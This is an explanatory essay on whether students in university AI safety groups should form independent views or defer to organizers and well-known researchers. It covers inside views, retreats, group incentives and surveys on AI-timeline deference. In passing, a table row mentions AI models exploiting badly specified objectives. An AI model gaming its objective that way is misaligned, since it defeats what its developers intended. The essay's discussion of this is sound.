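# Should students in AI safety groups form their own views or defer to organizers and well-known researchers?

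## What are students being asked to do, and where does the advice come from?

University AI safety groups are student societies whose members study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. *AI Safety University Organizing*, written in 2024 by organizers of 13 such groups, estimates that there are about 70 worldwide, up from nearly none a few years earlier. Many grew out of student groups for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Most students join through a reading group. At MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), about ten students meet two facilitators every week for eight weeks, with dinner, no homework and no background required, according to MAIA's *Get Involved* page. Students who stay can join research discussions, programming bootcamps and weekend retreats with Harvard's group. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative took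 more than 150 people into its introductory courses, according to its *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026*, and also runs research projects and public talks.

Introductory courses raise the hardest questions early, including timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some high level of ability, such as doing most human jobs. In MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* curriculum for summer 2026, timelines come right after the introduction to machine learning and before any session on how AI systems go wrong or how to make them safe. AISST, the Harvard group, opens the topic list for its equivalent course, the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, with expert predictions and when to expect transformative effects. A student in the second week can follow a graph of AI progress, but judging what it implies takes knowledge of machine learning, economics and forecasting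 that few undergraduates have, and specialists who have it disagree. Organizers want members to think about which degree to finish and which job to look for, and both decisions depend partly on timelines.

Students in AI safety groups are often told to work out the answers for themselves instead of taking them from organizers or famous researchers. The usual phrase is "form an inside view". By 2022 people in effective altruism were urging organizers to do this too, and the researcher Neel Nanda heard the same advice when he was entering the field. Some groups build events around it. Lenny McCline, who organized a UCLA retreat in 2022, recounts that twelve students spent most of a Saturday writing their own forecasts of AI development. One student said afterwards that until then they had relied on a weighted average of some senior researchers' views.

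### Deference, impressions and inside views

Suppose someone asks a student, Ruth, when AI will be able to do most human jobs. She guesses 25 years, based on the charts in her reading group and a summer in a hospital billing office. Her facilitator and two researchers on the reading list say five.

Deference means adopting someone else's view, wholly or partly, because you think they know better or because others expect it of you. Ruth defers wholly if she switches to five years because her facilitator has studied the matter longer, and partly if she moves to 15 for the same reason. She also defers, for a worse reason, if she says "five" because others in the room seem to want her to.

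Her estimate of 25 years is her independent impression, meaning what she would believe from her own evidence and reasoning before giving weight to what others believe. *Independent impression*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes it as a belief formed by a process that leaves out deference. Other people's arguments can still change it. If Ruth becomes convinced by an argument in one of the essays that AI will speed up AI research, and she cuts her estimate to 15 years for that reason, then 15 years is her new independent impression. She has given no weight to the fact that the essay's author estimates five years.

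Next she considers that three better-informed people all say five years, gives that some weight and settles on ten. This is her all-things-considered view, and it is the natural one to use when she decides whether a long doctorate makes sense.

An inside view is one Ruth can support with her own model and arguments. Her figure becomes an inside view once she can set out which abilities AI still lacks, how fast it is gaining them and how long employers will take to use them. Until then, it is an independent impression with little reasoning behind it. An inside view takes more work than an independent impression about timelines, which nearly everyone can give on request.

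Forecasters use "inside view" differently, usually to warn against it. A forecaster who takes the inside view predicts from the details of the case at hand, while one who takes the outside view predicts from a base rate, meaning how similar cases turned out. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team that has to design an academic curriculum. One can estimate the time it needs from the details of this curriculum and these designers, or from how long earlier teams took over similar ones. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people who take the inside view forecast too optimistically because they anchor on their plans and scenarios.

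That finding does not count against students thinking for themselves. If Ruth expects AI to take decades to spread through workplaces because earlier technologies did, a forecaster would call that an outside view, but a student group would call it her inside view, since the argument is her own and she can defend it.

### Proof sketches and "sorry"

Much of the advice goes back to *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, which Buck Shlegeris posted on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum on 28 May 2020. Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote it to explain the thinking behind a workshop he had run that February for committed members of the EA movement. The post is about EA and its student groups, which many of today's AI safety groups grew out of. Shlegeris was fairly sure the habits he recommended were healthy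 for him, thought they were fairly likely to help other people, and found it plausible that they would improve the community.

Shlegeris starts from his own case. The argument that first won him over was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knows how to choose a good goal for it, so trying to find out might be valuable. Later he saw how much this assumed. AI might gain power gradually, which makes extinction a less obvious outcome. Some other upheaval, such as nanotechnology or a dictatorship entrenched by technology, might come first. Or technical safety research might be very hard to do until people know more about the technology that will go into such an AI. Shlegeris thought these objections were all reasonable and answerable, and ten years on he still accepted the conclusion. He didn't blame himself for having believed it early, but he thought he had been wrong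 not to notice that his argument was what mathematicians call a proof sketch, which conveys why something might be true without dealing with every detail as a proof must.

People who confuse the two reason badly with the argument, or repeat it where it isn't relevant. They fail to recognize objections that should change their minds. They also look arrogant and careless when a listener discovers that they never understood the argument, and Shlegeris admitted he was particularly guilty of this.

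His remedy comes from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. A user can type the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will treat that step as proved and check the rest. A user might start with a single "sorry" for the whole proof, split it into three smaller ones, and fill these in over time. Shlegeris proposes that people treat their reasons for working on AI safety the same way. If one step is "because Nick Bostrom says so" (Bostrom is the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*), they can go on believing it, but they now know what kind of news should change their mind.

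Here is how Ruth might write out "I should work on AI safety".

| Step | What she has for it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that can do most human jobs may well arrive during my career. | She can explain the trends herself. **Sorry:** that they will continue as far as most jobs, which she takes from her facilitator. | Several years of flat progress, or systems that pass every test and still fail at ordinary office work. |
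| 2. Such AI could easily end up with goals its developers did not intend, and do catastrophic harm. | She has studied cases of models exploiting badly specified objectives. **Sorry:** the step from those cases to catastrophe, which she takes from the reading list. | Evidence that training keeps producing the intended behavior as models grow more capable. |
| 3. Research done now can reduce that danger. | **Sorry:** the organizers say so. | Safety methods from older models that stop working on much newer ones. |
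| 4. I would do more good at this than at anything else open to me. | She knows her skills and what she enjoys. **Sorry:** the comparison with other causes, which comes from a careers adviser. | A research project that goes badly, or news that the field has plenty of people like her. |

Where Ruth relies on trust, news about the people she trusts matters as well as news about AI. If she learns that the organizers took step 3 from an essay she has already read, their agreement with its author adds little evidence for that step. She can also split any "sorry" into smaller claims. Step 2, for example, includes at least the claims that training can instill the wrong goals, that developers would fail to notice, and that the failure would be too large to correct. She may find that she can defend one of these and has never thought about the others.

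The list also corrects overconfidence. If Ruth gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. That may be enough to justify a career, but it is well below the 80 percent she might have given the whole.

Shlegeris did not want people to rely on a single chain of argument like this one. He thought that outside mathematics it is often better to weigh many separate arguments, so that he could often change his mind about one of them while his larger beliefs moved slowly. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who commented under the post, doubted the distinction because weighing many arguments is also a way of calculating a conclusion. Ngo thought that most people in AI safety have, or should have, a few clear cruxes for being in the field. A crux is a claim that would change your conclusion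 if you changed your mind about it, and each of Ruth's four steps is one. But if she knows of other good reasons to do the work, losing a step weakens her case less than the multiplication implies.

### Listening to experts and choosing research

Shlegeris applied the same thinking to talks. A listener can try to learn the speaker's beliefs well enough to predict what the speaker would say about a new question. Or the listener can keep the arguments that hold up on their own and ignore what the speaker concludes from them. He saw a place for both, since nobody has time to examine every argument. But a student who only learns beliefs ends up able to imitate an expert well without being able to tell where the expert is wrong. He also liked conversations in which both sides look for cruxes, partly because they go tolerably well even when one person turns out to know far more.

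Shlegeris recommended that people already doing research make end-to-end arguments, which trace how their daily work would lead to a good outcome in the world. He once asked an AI safety researcher how their project, if it went as well as possible, would make powerful AI easier to align. The researcher had not really thought about it, and Shlegeris believed the work was less useful as a result.

Jeff Kaufman objected in the comments that a lot of academic research has no such goal. He said people play with things they poorly understand until they understand them better, and that AI safety might advance fastest through many projects that look unpromising from end to end. Shlegeris clarified on 3 June, in a reply that readers of the advice easily miss, that researchers should have a case that persuades themselves, even if it persuades nobody else. He was also happy for people to follow hunches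 and play with exciting ideas, as he did himself. But he still thought that people who choose problems by asking what is important to solve do noticeably better work, though he called this an anecdotal impression.

Another commenter, Max Daniel, described how little a beginner can reasonably be expected to explain about their choice of research. If someone studying how to make machine learning models transparent can say only that they saw the term on a list of research directions, Daniel would expect little from the work. If they can say that they chose to understand transparency first because it would help in many possible futures, and can show that they know the arguments about AI risk, he might be optimistic about their whole career. He might still advise a very junior person with a complete story that depends on mathematical logic to work through a logic textbook and all its exercises.

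### Two ways for a group to go wrong

Shlegeris described two bad cultures, but the advice to students often repeats only his complaint about the first, in which people are too embarrassed to ask questions or admit that they find a standard argument unconvincing. Weak consensus beliefs survive because nobody questions them. Newcomers notice that members cannot explain what they believe, and the ones who care most about careful argument leave.

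In the other culture, nobody is allowed to believe anything on trust. Members treat you as "a chump" for accepting a claim because people you respect accept it, and they look down on jobs that don't give people license to think about the whole picture. Shlegeris wanted people who run events or handle logistics to feel no shame at having a rougher model of the world than people who build such models for a living. He also wanted people to be able to act on arguments they had not fully checked, and to say they were confused about one step without seeming to challenge the conclusion. A student who changed her mind about a subquestion would not have to say right away what she now thought about the main question.

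He wrote that some people in EA had better opinions than others, through longer involvement, full-time work on the questions or access to private discussions, and that deferring to them was often healthy. But he worried about people who only defer, because they get no practice in the skill that made the experts worth listening to and probably never learn the arguments the experts find convincing. They also tend to trust too readily what they imagine the experts think, which may differ from what the experts actually think.

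### Had students changed?

Part of the worry came from Shlegeris's comparison of earlier and later EA student groups. In 2015 and 2016 he spent a lot of time with Stanford's EA club, whose members argued about which causes mattered most and were suspicious of the movement's organizations. Those organizations disagreed so widely that some of them had to be wrong. The student group members he was meeting by 2020 seemed to him less skeptical and less independent. He attributed much of this to a more uniform message, now that longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, clearly dominated. He also sensed more disapproval of public argument over causes, but said he might just have become more afraid of being obnoxious. The comparison rests on his memory of a club full of his close friends and his impressions of students he met later, and he qualified it himself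 with "if this is indeed true".

David Moss, a researcher who surveys the EA community, offered a different explanation in a comment on Shlegeris's post. He suggested that people may always have been equally ready to defer, but had no clear consensus to defer to in 2015. He recalled that many early members deferred to the charity evaluator GiveWell and the giving pledge organization Giving What We Can as experts, and thought of MIRI's circle as eccentrics outside the mainstream. Moss agreed that deference was widespread by 2020, and thought the culture encouraged it through approval, jobs and grants, regardless of what senior figures said about independent thought.

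Shlegeris found this interesting but still saw a difference. He pointed out that AI safety researchers disagreed a great deal about which problems mattered, yet people in the field seemed less inclined to argue with one another than the Stanford students had been. This is a fair test of Moss's idea because the topic has no consensus, and it counts somewhat against him. It doesn't refute him, since students can quietly pick different experts in 2020 just as they did in 2015, and neither man had figures. A 2025 comment by Noah Birnbaum points the other way, on equally thin evidence. He wrote that people at the University of Chicago had a healthy skepticism of EA beliefs, but added that he might be generalizing from himself.

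Ngo mainly objected to the advice about whom to trust. Shlegeris had written that people's opinions generally improve the longer they have been in EA. Ngo replied that this fails on every issue where the community is systematically wrong. If AI risk is not a big deal, for example, then years in EA make a person's view of it worse, and other members won't notice because they share the error. Shlegeris answered that he had meant the claim as an average and agreed that members' opinions are correlated. Ngo still thought it odd to consider only deference to other members, as though "EA experts" and "people with good opinions" were the same group. Another commenter suggested that a movement could bet on its shared views and accept the risk of being wrong, as a startup does. Ngo replied that a startup eventually learns from the market that it has failed, while a movement that is wrong about how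 to do good may get no such signal and can keep drawing money and people into the wrong thing.

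## Do students in these groups defer, and what leads them to?

Some students say they deferred to organizers or well-known researchers, and several organizers say they have watched others do it. No published study appears to have measured how much members of AI safety groups defer, or whether they defer more than they used to. The evidence consists of essays by people who joined, ran or left a group, the comments under those essays, and a couple of surveys of the wider EA movement. Most of it dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns EA student groups, whose introductory courses also taught the case for working on AI risk.

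The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports and trains organizers, was among the people who saw the most groups. In a 2023 reply to a critic, this person wrote that about the most common reason for turning a group down was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. The reply gave no numbers. These applicants wanted to lead discussions, so they were presumably keener than the average member.

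### Who stays

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a 2022 essay by someone put off by their university's EA group, describes a friend elsewhere who joined an introductory course. In the first session, the organizers presented their basic arguments and asked for criticism, so he offered some. By his account, they thanked him, gave no reply that satisfied him, and then built on the claims he had disputed without returning to them.

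The essay then describes two imagined students in such a session. Alice has argued with communists, crypto enthusiasts and other people with strange ideas. She expects facilitators who work from professors' arguments to say things an undergraduate can't answer on the spot, so she isn't persuaded when she can't answer them. She raises objections and is thanked for them, but remains unimpressed. Bob has no plan for his life and would secretly like someone to give him one. The arguments are new to him and seem very persuasive, and the organizers keep mentioning top researchers. He isn't sure how he would find out if they were wrong. He also wants them to be right, because then he gets important work and close friends who share his values.

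An organizer who hopes to produce ten committed members this year may well choose to spend a free hour with Bob. Suppose 100 students take the course, half like Alice and half like Bob, and 10 percent of the Alices stay on compared with 30 percent of the Bobs. The group gains 20 members, 15 of them Bobs. Because many of the students who disagreed have left, a visitor could find the members all in agreement and mistakenly think they had talked one another into it.

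Those figures are invented, but groups do lose most of the people who try them. *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, the Georgia Tech group's account of 2024–25, estimates that fewer than 20 percent of the people who take its introductory course become engaged members. More than 90 percent of its organizers and engaged members came through that course, so any filtering there affects who teaches it next. *Bad Omens* adds that fast growth makes this worse. If a movement doubles every year, half its members have been in it for less than a year, and the essay mentions student group leaders who had known about EA for only a few months.

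The essay is weak evidence. It draws on the experiences of the writer and four friends, only two of whom had attended an EA event. Better evidence would be hard to get, because students who leave rarely explain why and have good reason to give a polite answer if an organizer asks.

### Retreats and the burden of proof

Dave Banerjee published *University EA Groups Need Fixing* in August 2023, shortly after resigning as president of Columbia University's EA group. Three months after getting involved, he had gone to a large EA conference in San Francisco, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then to a retreat for people building student groups. Everyone there was discussing ideas he knew nothing about, so he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". He knew he shouldn't change his beliefs too much after any one conversation, but almost everybody told him that AI safety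 was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. Several months later, after rereading some criticisms of EA, including *Bad Omens*, he decided he had been "duped".

Banerjee's explanation is mostly about time. For five days, a newcomer hears confident claims and has no chance to read the counterarguments, because they are there to talk to people. Disagreeing with the organizers in an unfamiliar place also feels exposed. A student who checks the claims at home starts with an unusually high level of belief in them and has to find reasons to lower it.

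Banerjee's own story also includes a counterexample, a retreat he later ran for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and Penn. He felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take EA seriously. Perhaps the schedule matters less than who attends, since nearly everyone he met in California was already convinced, while the students at his own retreat were all new. The CEA team leader rejected his idea that retreats work mainly by disabling people's defenses against bad arguments, and said that students seldom get time for large questions in an ordinary week. But in the same reply, the team leader described those first retreats as intense and recommended having another community to go back to.

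The pressure continued after Banerjee got home. People in EA approved when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and nobody asked him why. When he later said he might not be one, he had to explain himself. If only dissent has to be explained, a student who is unsure will find it easier to agree than to defend a doubt against people with far more practice. A student who agrees may never find out how many steps of the argument they have taken on trust.

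Students can put this pressure on themselves too. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a first-person account by a mathematics graduate who had read two of the standard books on AI risk and taken a course on it. The writer still found it hard to say what they really thought, partly because they didn't understand why other people thought the subject important. They also avoided making up their mind, for fear of concluding that AI risk didn't matter.

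Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, replied to Banerjee that he too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He worried most that he might hold very different views if he had landed in a different social environment. He thought the problem was hard to avoid in a group that tries both to find the truth and to change the world. Someone who thinks the end of the world is near sees a person who disagrees as useless at best, and at worst as spreading misinformation.

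Banerjee suspected that he overestimated how much facilitators influence people. He thought students mostly become highly engaged because their views already matched the movement's. Similarly, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has noticed that almost all of its members who completed competitive fellowships or seem likely to stay in the field had expressed interest in AI safety early on. If that is the usual pattern, introductory courses more often attract people who already agree than persuade people who don't, and much of what looks like deference is agreement that students already had.

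That explanation is incomplete, though, because Banerjee says the retreat changed his own mind. The two causes can also work together. In the last week of a course Banerjee led, he asked five students to name the most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two chose global health, and two chose AI safety, though neither of the students who chose AI safety had any background in AI. He now thinks he should have helped those two examine their reasoning. Instead, he pushed them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and he didn't follow up with the other three.

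### What groups count

MacAskill also pointed out in his reply that organizers want their group to succeed, and that when they judge whether it has, new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. *Bad Omens* makes the same complaint using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A movement's leaders may want a larger community that also reasons well, but a second-year student hears only that there should be more committed members by the summer. One organizer admitted to the essay's writer that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make them.

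Groups still count placements. In July 2026, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative opened its retrospective on the year by reporting that it had placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles, including paid fellowships and full-time jobs. Some went to METR, which evaluates AI models, and MATS, a research training program. These roles are competitive, so the number shows that people outside the group thought well of its members. But it doesn't show whether a member had worked through the case for AI safety or had taken it on trust and was very good at machine learning.

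The same retrospective shows that the organizers do value independent thought. When they decide which members to invest in, they look for clear reasoning from first principles, awareness of uncertainty and the ability to change plans given new evidence. They also report that many students stopped doing the course readings, and they plan to spend more of the course on strategy and on explaining why AI safety matters. More time on strategy could give students practice at questioning the case for AI safety, but a student who hasn't done the reading has little to rely on except what the facilitator says.

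At the University of British Columbia, the founders of another group were more direct about wanting to persuade. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that within two years at least four people were working on AI safety because of the group, and that 15 or more "take the idea more seriously". Neither number would include a student who studied the arguments for a year and decided that the danger was exaggerated. The founders concede that their goals weren't well specified. Their surveys before and after the programs suggest only small shifts toward careers in the field, so a group that aims to persuade may not often succeed.

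*Bad Omens* concedes that counting committed people makes some sense for AI safety in particular. It considers one person who works on the problem worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who find it important but won't change careers. But a group can add to this count without anyone in it understanding the arguments better.

### Heroes

Students also defer to people they have never met. One member of the movement offered an explanation in an EA Forum post that listed complaints about respected figures, with every name blacked out. The member thought one figure focused on the wrong framing of the issues, another often seemed to think sloppily, and a third did a mediocre job on an important problem and might be crowding out better efforts. The member had never published these criticisms because they were half-formed or hard to justify briefly, they would upset someone, and often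 nobody could act on them.

It may be sensible for each person to keep quiet, but when hundreds do, newcomers read the praise, never hear the complaints, and conclude that the movement reveres its leading figures more than it does. Students who want to fit in may then copy a reverence that few older members feel. MacAskill described a similar gap in his reply to Banerjee. He said core researchers were often much more uncertain than the general mood suggested, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, were fairly skeptical that AI threatens human survival.

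One commenter replied that EA has hero-worship because it has many young members, not because of anything about EA itself. Another added that older members had known today's heroes when they were much less impressive students. The original poster thought a link with age was plausible but too weak to rely on, and preferred to judge by what a person says. Age can't explain why one student group would be more reverent than another, since their members are all about the same age. But if the first commenter is right, a student group would have some hero-worship even if its organizers did nothing to encourage it.

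### Whom people say they follow

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people in EA who gave a date for their timelines had formed an independent impression, and noticed that they seldom said how they had arrived at the date. Clarke worried that listeners might then treat each answer as separate evidence when all the answers were based on the views of the same ten or so people. This is called an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it.

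Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had also heard it from smart people, and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer no longer remembered what the threshold was. He remembered that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but it bothered him that almost nobody who believed the prediction could explain it.

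Clarke's post invited readers to take a survey, and the results, published in March 2023, covered 91 responses. The survey asked whom people deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecast of AI progress. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk, came next. Giving first choices more points than third choices changed the order slightly but left the same people on top.

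Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents may not resemble the forum's other readers, let alone students. It also didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name. The popularity of "myself" is especially hard to interpret because having an inside view was admired, which gave people who had one a reason to respond and others a reason to claim one. One commenter suggested that the results showed whom people claim to defer to. Even honest respondents might not know whom they defer to. Another commenter had warned under the original post that someone who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this a lot.

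The survey is now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it. *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes* (2025) quotes a later survey about a different kind of deference. In 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities asked people in EA whether the community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics instead of embracing contrarian views. Only 21 percent agreed, and 50 percent disagreed. Thomas Kwa replied that the question was ambiguous and that many people had probably reported how much they like being contrarian. In any case, someone can dismiss mainstream economists and still take their timelines from Cotra. In a comment on Clarke's post, Geoffrey Miller described a tribal habit of rejecting experts because they contradict the movement's dominant view. A student who picks up that habit may feel independent while following the group closely.

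Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, described frequently meeting highly involved members who still deferred on which cause to support or which career to choose. In a comment on the post, Kokotajlo, who had suggested Clarke's survey, doubted that people in EA defer unusually often. He compared them with the graduate students and law students he had known, and thought the main difference might be that people in EA say when they are deferring. Elsewhere, he thought, people just state their views and may not know why they hold them. David Moss suggested that people deferred just as readily in 2015 but had no clear consensus to follow. Either explanation would mean that deference had become easier to see without becoming more common.

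Two commenters made fair points in reply to Kokotajlo. One said that EA defers a lot by its own standards, whatever other groups do, and he agreed. The other said that people who announce their deference can still defer far too much. Kokotajlo thought that more people in EA should defer less, and found the habit particularly frustrating on AI timelines, a subject he knew well. His observation is hard to reconcile with Clarke's, since Clarke rarely heard people explain where their timelines came from. They may have been comparing EA with different things, Kokotajlo with law school and Clarke with what good reasoning would require.

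### Students who push back

Noah Birnbaum's belief that people at the University of Chicago are skeptical enough has some support in his other writing. In *Why You Should Become a University Group Organizer* (2025), he says that all his best thinking about which causes matter came from members who challenged his arguments, including students on the introductory course. An organizer is well placed to notice when members challenge arguments, but is also likely to think well of the group.

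In a comment on the Georgia Tech account of 2024–25, an organizer of Chicago's AI safety group wrote that they gave short timelines a much lower probability than most other organizers did, at Chicago and elsewhere. They suspected that this was why they kept finding reasons to plan for a longer future. So organizers can disagree with their peers in public and keep organizing. The comment also suggests that most organizers shared a view on timelines. The organizer mentioned three Chicago students who had dropped out of college, and associated this with taking short timelines seriously.

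*Are we cooked?* is the most detailed recent account, written by a Carnegie Mellon student who went to a workshop run by the MIT and Harvard groups in March 2026. It is unusual because the student wrote down their views during the flight there. They thought the world wouldn't end in five years and that students should stay in college and build solid foundations. They also believed companies exaggerated the race with China to escape regulation, and they generally opposed working for those companies.

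The weekend was much like the one Banerjee described. In one session an Anthropic employee asked the audience how likely they thought AI was to kill at least a billion people under various conditions. Many people there expected superintelligence within two to six years. On Saturday the student talked and thought about AI from ten in the morning until five the next morning.

The student changed their mind on some questions. They came to think there were real reasons to expect that AI might soon automate all research, and that working at OpenAI might not be inherently wrong. Meeting people at AI companies who were plainly worried about AI contributed to the second change. Such meetings can reasonably inform a view on whether working at an AI company is wrong, because the employees' sincerity is part of that question. They are much weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

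The student's other views did not change. They still wanted strong regulation, doubted that AI would take over research, and thought people paid too little attention to dangers from AI short of superintelligence. When another participant questioned the student's talk of "true knowledge" that AI couldn't replace, the student wondered whether they were just clinging to a comforting idea. The student had written down their opinions in advance, expecting to disagree, so they were probably harder to sway than most newcomers. They did much of their thinking after the workshop ended, alone on the MIT campus and then on a delayed flight to Pittsburgh. By then they still planned to go to graduate school, but were less sure when to start and whether it would do enough good.

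## Why form your own view if others know more?

The Carnegie Mellon student spent a weekend with people who worked at AI companies and still doubted that AI would take over research. That could have been a mistake. On most questions, a student can find someone with better judgment, and a student who only wants the right answer should usually believe that person.

### The case for believing people who know more

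Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is 80 percent sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the other two are equally reliable, so he should average their estimates and say 60 percent. Over thousands of such disagreements, he would do better by averaging than by leaning toward Adam. Adam knows all this too, so he should also say 60 percent. He can't then go higher because of his own reasons about the leaves, since those reasons already produced his 80 percent and he would be counting them twice.

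If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses is typically about three times closer to the truth than a single guess, and the average of a hundred is about ten times closer. Lewis compares your brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial.

A student may think they have spotted something the experts missed. Lewis gives the example of someone who has taken one economics class and believes they have a decisive argument against the minimum wage. Economists know that argument and still disagree about the policy, so they probably know other things the student doesn't. Showing that economists are biased doesn't help much unless the student is less biased and this makes up for knowing less. A student who finds a one-line refutation or proof of AI risk in the third week of a reading group is in a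 similar position.

In a comment on Joey Savoie's 2022 post about deference culture, Stefan Schubert argued that when you weigh up the effects of an action, you shouldn't in general give special weight to your own beliefs about them. Most people do, and he thought members of the effective altruism movement had moved away from this habit, but probably not far enough. Asked for examples, he said he couldn't demonstrate that anyone had deferred too little, because readers would judge each case by whether they agreed with the decision. His argument therefore rests on a general human tendency, and we can't infer much from it about a newcomer at a retreat, who may be giving their own beliefs hardly any weight.

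Neither argument is a reason for students to believe their organizer. Lewis complained that the movement was too confident in its disputes with outside experts while it deferred heavily to a few leaders of its own. A student who took his advice on AI would look well beyond the reading list, and would then have to decide which experts to count, which can be hard. In Lewis's example from the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have said that nobody was about to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said the opposite. To choose between them, you need to know that the question is about physics. Timelines might be a question for machine learning researchers, economists or forecasters, and a student who knows nothing about the subject can't tell which.

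### What an inside view is for

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda describes taking the advice to heart. He began to take AI safety seriously in his last year as an undergraduate. He thought he had to work out for himself whether the problem was real and which research would help, and that he had to do so before he graduated or he might choose the wrong work. Many smart people in the field contradicted one another, so he was trying to solve a problem that most of them must have got wrong. He also felt that working on something because smart people endorsed it was low-status, which is close to the culture Shlegeris warned about, where nobody may take anything on trust. The anxiety nearly made him give up on the field, and he had an easy alternative in quantitative finance.

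Instead, Nanda took a year out and did three AI safety internships in a row, knowing he could still go into finance afterward. A researcher at OpenAI told him that he too had started without clear views and formed them gradually at work. Nanda then joined Anthropic to study the inner workings of neural networks, though he wasn't sure it was his best option. Months later, he was glad he had joined, and he still deferred to others on parts of the case for his own research.

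Nanda considers four reasons for forming an inside view. He is pretty unconvinced by the obvious one, which is to find the truth. He doesn't find it hard to identify people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and can believe what they believe. He happily defers to Lewis on biosecurity, for example. He gives a little more weight to the health of the community, since people who think for themselves sometimes notice what the experts have missed, but he wouldn't spend more than 5 percent of his effort on it.

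Motivation matters most to him, because he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he says other people differ. He also cares a lot about research quality. Researchers make many small decisions every day, and they make them better if they have their own sense of what is going on and why it matters. The same is true in pure mathematics, though, so a researcher can have excellent judgment about a problem whose solution would do nothing to make AI safer.

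Nanda illustrates this with ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who can't tell which of them is right should give each a 10 percent chance. But dividing a year equally among their ten research programs would leave about five weeks for each, probably too little to produce anything. He thinks the newcomer would do far better to pick one researcher at random, fully adopt that person's views and get to work.

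This is a good argument for using the researcher's view as a working assumption, but not for believing it, since picking a researcher at random doesn't make that researcher more likely to be right. The newcomer can rely on the view to decide which experiment to run next, but should still give it a 10 percent chance of being right when a friend asks which program is the most promising. What other newcomers do also matters. Suppose exactly one of the ten researchers is right. If ten newcomers each choose a different program, one of them is certain to choose the right one, whereas if they all follow the most famous researcher, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them does.

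### "Overrated"

In a later post, Nanda wrote that people often wildly overrate inside views. An inside view feels like a description of the world to the person who has it, but many people's inside views contradict each other, so they can't all be right. As crude alternatives, he proposed listing five respected alignment researchers and either taking a majority vote on every question or picking one of them at random and adopting all of that person's beliefs. He predicted that this would track the truth better than the vast majority of inside views. He also thought that nobody could form a view of timelines without some deference, since probably no one is close to being an expert in every field involved.

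Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the reason to form an inside view is that it leads to better research, and quoted an earlier post by Nanda in support. In Shah's example, a beginner, Bob, asks an expert, Alice, what to work on. She says "robustness", meaning how reliably neural networks behave in unfamiliar conditions. Her one-word answer summarizes a detailed picture of how AI might go wrong. Without that picture, Bob will probably improve some kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind, and Shah gives him perhaps a 1 percent chance of making valuable progress.

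Suppose Bob thinks it over and decides that impact regularization, which tries to stop AI systems from causing large side effects, matters more. Alice is still more likely to be right. But Bob understands why impact regularization might help, and Shah gave him perhaps a 50 percent chance of making valuable progress on it. Robustness would have to be more than 50 times as valuable to be the better choice, and Shah doubted that it was. These percentages are guesses, and a good supervisor would change them. Shah added that if Alice could mentor Bob, Bob would probably do more good by carrying out her plans than by choosing either project on his own.

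Nanda largely agreed. He had also been writing for people who might go into policy, operations or organizing, and had often seen others push them to form inside views. Shah thought such people should understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions, which takes much less work than forming a researcher's inside view. Shah asked what share of people who try to build inside views run into the kind of trouble Nanda had. Nanda wasn't sure, but guessed 40 percent.

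### When two students both say 50 percent

Deferring also affects the people who listen to you. Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, each start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will do most human jobs within ten years. Ana finds evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she multiplies her odds by 4 and gets 4 to 4, or 50 percent. Ben finds separate evidence that is just as strong and also reaches 50 percent. If they pool their evidence, they multiply the starting odds by 4 twice and get 16 to 4, or 80 percent.

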